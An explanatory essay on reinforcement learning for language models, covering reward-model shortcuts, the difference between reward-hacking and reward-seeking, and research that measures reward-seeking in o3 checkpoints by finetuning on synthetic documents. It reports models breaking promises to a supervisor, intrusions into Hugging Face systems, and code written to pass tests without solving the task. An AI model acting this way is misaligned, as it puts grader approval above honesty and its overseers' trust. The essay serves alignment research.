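In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from scores on its own attempts instead of from answers supplied in advance. *Watch a Brain Learn* (Bhatia and Banerjee, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated creature that has two neurons for its eyes and two for its flippers. Three numbers control its behaviour, and its score is the average amount of light it encounters. Before each trial, the program changes the numbers slightly at random. If the creature scores better than before, the program shifts the numbers in the direction of that change. If it scores worse, the program shifts them in the opposite direction.

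With a language model, an attempt is an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and a grader gives it a reward $r$. In the simplest method, each attempt changes the model's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives this answer, $b$ is the average reward and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Answers that score above average become more likely, and those that score below average become less likely.

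The user's wishes affect this formula only through $r$. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) compares the danger of getting $r$ wrong to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. But a model can also learn the wrong rule from a correct reward. In one experiment, an agent in a video game was rewarded for reaching a coin, always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

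### Shortcuts in the grader

For programming and mathematics, the grader can be a program that runs tests or checks the final answer. For most other requests, developers use a reward model, a network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. It gives each answer a score, and the usual training loss treats the difference between the scores as a prediction:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}.$$

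If answer $a$ scores two points more than answer $b$, the predicted probability that people prefer $a$ is about 88%.

Reward models can learn shortcuts from these pairs, just as BERT did from MNLI. If people usually prefer the more thorough answer, and thorough answers are usually longer, length predicts the preference. A challenge set for this shortcut pairs a correct, plain answer with a wrong one that is longer or better presented. The examples here are invented answers to the question "How many legs does a spider have?"

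| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Preferred by the length shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Eight. | Spiders are fascinating animals! Like other small crawling creatures, they have six legs, arranged in three pairs. | wrong answer |
| Spiders have eight legs, arranged in four pairs, which distinguishes them from insects. | Six. | correct answer |

As with HANS, the two kinds of pair need separate scores, because a reward model that always prefers the longer answer gets the same average score as one that guesses. Adding pairs of the first kind to the training data supplies counterexamples to the length shortcut, but if the shorter answer is correct in all of them, the model could learn to prefer short answers instead.

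A flawed grader also affects the language model trained on its scores. MNLI contained too few counterexamples to the overlap heuristic, but most of them were labelled correctly. By contrast, a reward model biased towards long answers gives the wrong answer in the first row the higher score, so training pushes the language model towards padding even when the longer answer is wrong. Language models used as graders can also be flawed, like the judges whose verdicts usually stayed the same when an edit changed what a text claimed.

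### Reward-hacking and reward-seeking

A language model can exploit a flaw in a grader without having any concept of a grader. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, therefore distinguishes *reward-hacking*, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend, from *reward-seeking*, which means working out what would earn a high reward and acting on that. A model can also engage in reward-seeking without reward-hacking.

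| Behaviour | Reward-hacking | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| A boat in a racing game spins in circles because this earns points | yes | no |
| A model could write code that passes the tests without solving the task, but decides against it because a grader would probably notice | no | yes |
| A model writes such code because it concludes that this will score higher | yes | yes |
| A model solves the task as intended, without considering the score | no | no |

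The second and fourth models give the same answer, so a test of the code can't distinguish them. They may behave differently when the second model concludes that nobody is checking. Meinke, who helped develop the main test for reward-seeking, thinks current models are generally reward-seeking. He cites an incident in which models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argues that training can't have rewarded this action, so the models must have reached it by pursuing a high score. That explanation is plausible, but a single incident doesn't show what the models would have done if they had expected a different score.

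### Teaching a model what its grader prefers

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed a test that does vary the expected score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers change that belief and measure whether the behaviour changes too.

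The easiest way to test for this shortcut would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt. In one example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, while a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model answered 4. But a capable model may not believe such a statement, or may recognise it as a test. In another example, a model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that, which looks like loyalty to the user but was an attempt to please the graders.

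Reading the model's reasoning isn't reliable either. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that on tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of the transcripts, a model acted for the grader without mentioning one.

Højmark and colleagues instead finetune the model on documents that a language model has written as if a false claim were true. These include news articles, internal memos and academic papers. They describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI model acting on it, since the model might simply copy that behaviour. The procedure has four steps:

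1. Choose two incompatible ways of doing something, such as building a list in Python with a one-line "comprehension" or with a longer loop.
2. Finetune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and another party, such as users, prefers loops.
3. Finetune a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, and count how often each uses comprehensions.

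Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be the rate of behaviour $f$ in the copy taught that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the alternative. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of +100 percentage points, and one that always follows the other party has a gap of −100. A model that ignores both has a gap of zero, whichever style it normally prefers. Like selectivity in the car-wash experiments, the gap compares behaviour in two situations meant to differ in one respect.

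The documents need to describe both parties. In earlier experiments, Højmark and colleagues had taught models about only one party at a time, and it hardly mattered which one. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and began using comprehensions. A model that aimed only to help users could likewise infer their wishes from the grader's, unless the documents say that users want the opposite.

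### Controls

The researchers used three style choices with no correct answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether code should recover from an error or stop. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European regulation, which they expected to matter little to a model writing code. Each copy of the model trained on about 9,200 documents, about 4,600 for each of two parties' preferences, with equal amounts of text for each party.

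To check that the measure detects whom a model aims to please, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the party it had been trained to please, so the measure doesn't always point to the grader.

Another check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had independently trained to reward-hack. The trained version of gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 86 points for comprehensions, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less in the trained version of Kimi K2.5, but Redwood Research also thought that this model had learned to reward-hack less thoroughly. These results support the measure, though they show that the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader.

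### The trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested checkpoints of o3 saved at different stages of one RL run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so these were not the versions that OpenAI released. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader increased from the early checkpoints to the late ones. In comparisons between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, the gap stayed small and changed comparatively little. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

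A preference for loops is harmless, so the researchers also taught the models about honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, while the other learned the reverse. In the test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete the task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

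| Checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards completion | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

A difference in percentages can understate an effect when a rate $R$ is already close to 0% or 100%. For the coding tests, the researchers therefore report the difference in log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$. On this scale, the gap for the promises is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one, so the increase does not come from the choice of scale. The late checkpoint's behaviour also depended more on the grader in a second test, where the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

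The late checkpoint's honesty depended mostly on who it thought was rewarding it, but a developer who saw only the 9% figure might conclude that it was more honest than the early one.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RL with automatically checked answers. The effect did not appear. This doesn't refute the result for o3, since the models and their training differ, but it is evidence against assuming that RL always makes a model seek reward.

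### What the documents may change

Finetuning a model to hold a belief can change more than the belief. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before this finetuning as it did after finetuning on documents describing a grader that rewarded completion, so nearly all of the 78-point gap came from the opposite documents, which made it more honest. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced broken promises well below the original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more salient to both copies. Comparing the two copies removes much of this effect, because both were trained on text about honesty, but neither copy's rate is a good estimate of the original model's.

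The measure also depends on how well the model remembers the documents, because poor recall would shrink the gap and hide reward-seeking. In early experiments, models could state the new facts when asked but often failed to use them while working. The researchers changed the usual finetuning method to make the facts more prominent, but recall remained low on some tasks.

It could also affect the trend. Suppose the early checkpoint already favoured the grader slightly, and later checkpoints only remembered the documents better. The grader gap would then grow even if the underlying preference had not changed. The flat results for other parties don't rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and the leadership would have a gap near zero however well it remembered their wishes. Ruling it out would require checkpoints that recall the documents about equally well.

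Finetuning also made some outputs end in garbled text, and the researchers excluded these along with answers that contained no valid solution. They acknowledge that an unnoticed difference between the documents could still favour one party. Swapping the preferences between the two copies cancels a general tendency to use comprehensions, but not a difference in how persuasive the documents about each party are.

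### When variety removes a shortcut and when it selects one

More varied finetuning data weakened some of the shortcuts in NLI and image recognition. In RL, it would also help the agent that ran to the right. If the coin were on the left in some levels, running right would earn no reward there, and looking for the coin would do better. Variety would also discourage a model from marking difficult software tests to be skipped if other tasks had no such tests, because the shortcut would score badly on some of those tasks.

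A reward-seeking model that correctly judges what the grader rewards will score well in every new environment, because the grader sets the score. No environment can therefore provide a counterexample to reward-seeking. The intended rule does equally well if the grader is perfect, and worse if the grader is flawed. Højmark and colleagues conclude that expanding the training data may not remove reward-seeking.

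More varied training might even encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during RL. It predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, and reward-seeking is one of these. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at first.

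A simplified calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose that a model rarely tries a strategy that would earn it extra reward. Under the update rule given earlier, the probability $p$ of using the strategy grows at a rate of about $kp^2$, where $k$ depends on the step size and the extra reward. One factor of $p$ is there because the model has to try the strategy before it can earn anything from it. The other is there because the same change in the parameters moves a very small probability less than a moderate one. Solving for $p$ gives

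$$p(t) = \frac{p_0}{1 - k p_0 t},$$

so a strategy that starts with probability $p_0$ becomes common after about $1/(kp_0)$ updates.

Now divide the same training equally among $N$ environments. A trick that works in only one of them, with a starting probability of $q_0$, gets one update in $N$ and takes about $N/(kq_0)$ updates in total to become common. Reward-seeking works everywhere, so it can learn from every update and still takes about $1/(kp_0)$. It becomes common first if

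$$N > \frac{q_0}{p_0}.$$

If the model tries the local trick in one attempt out of 100 and reward-seeking in one out of 10,000, it learns reward-seeking first once there are more than 100 environments. The order matters because once one strategy solves an environment, switching to another adds little reward. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the boundary between the two outcomes is a straight line, and *Physics of RL* reports roughly the same shape for its own model.

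The calculation assumes that what the model learns about pleasing one grader carries over completely to the others. It also compares reward-seeking only with local tricks. Trying to do what the user wants is also a general strategy, and it gains just as much from variety. Variety therefore favours general strategies over local ones, but it doesn't determine which general strategy becomes common first. That depends on how often the model tries each at the start and how much reward each earns, and errors in the grader favour reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes related motives that are also candidates, such as wanting to be deployed regardless of reward.

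The o3 results don't test the prediction about variety, because the checkpoints differ in how much training they had, not in how varied it was. The same is true of the Olmo comparison. Apollo Research reports checking its framework in several RL setups, but the framework could describe how traits spread in those setups and some of its predictions about larger models could still be wrong. A direct test would train copies of one model with the same amount of compute and equally accurate graders but different numbers of environments, then measure the grader gap in each.

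OpenAI has tried to make training favour a better general strategy. It trained a model mostly on standard RL data, with a small share that rewarded beneficial traits, and reports that the model's behaviour improved well beyond the situations in that share. This is encouraging, but a model that had only learned that graders reward such traits could improve on the same tests. Teaching two copies of the model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards would help show whether it had learned the traits themselves or only how to please the grader.
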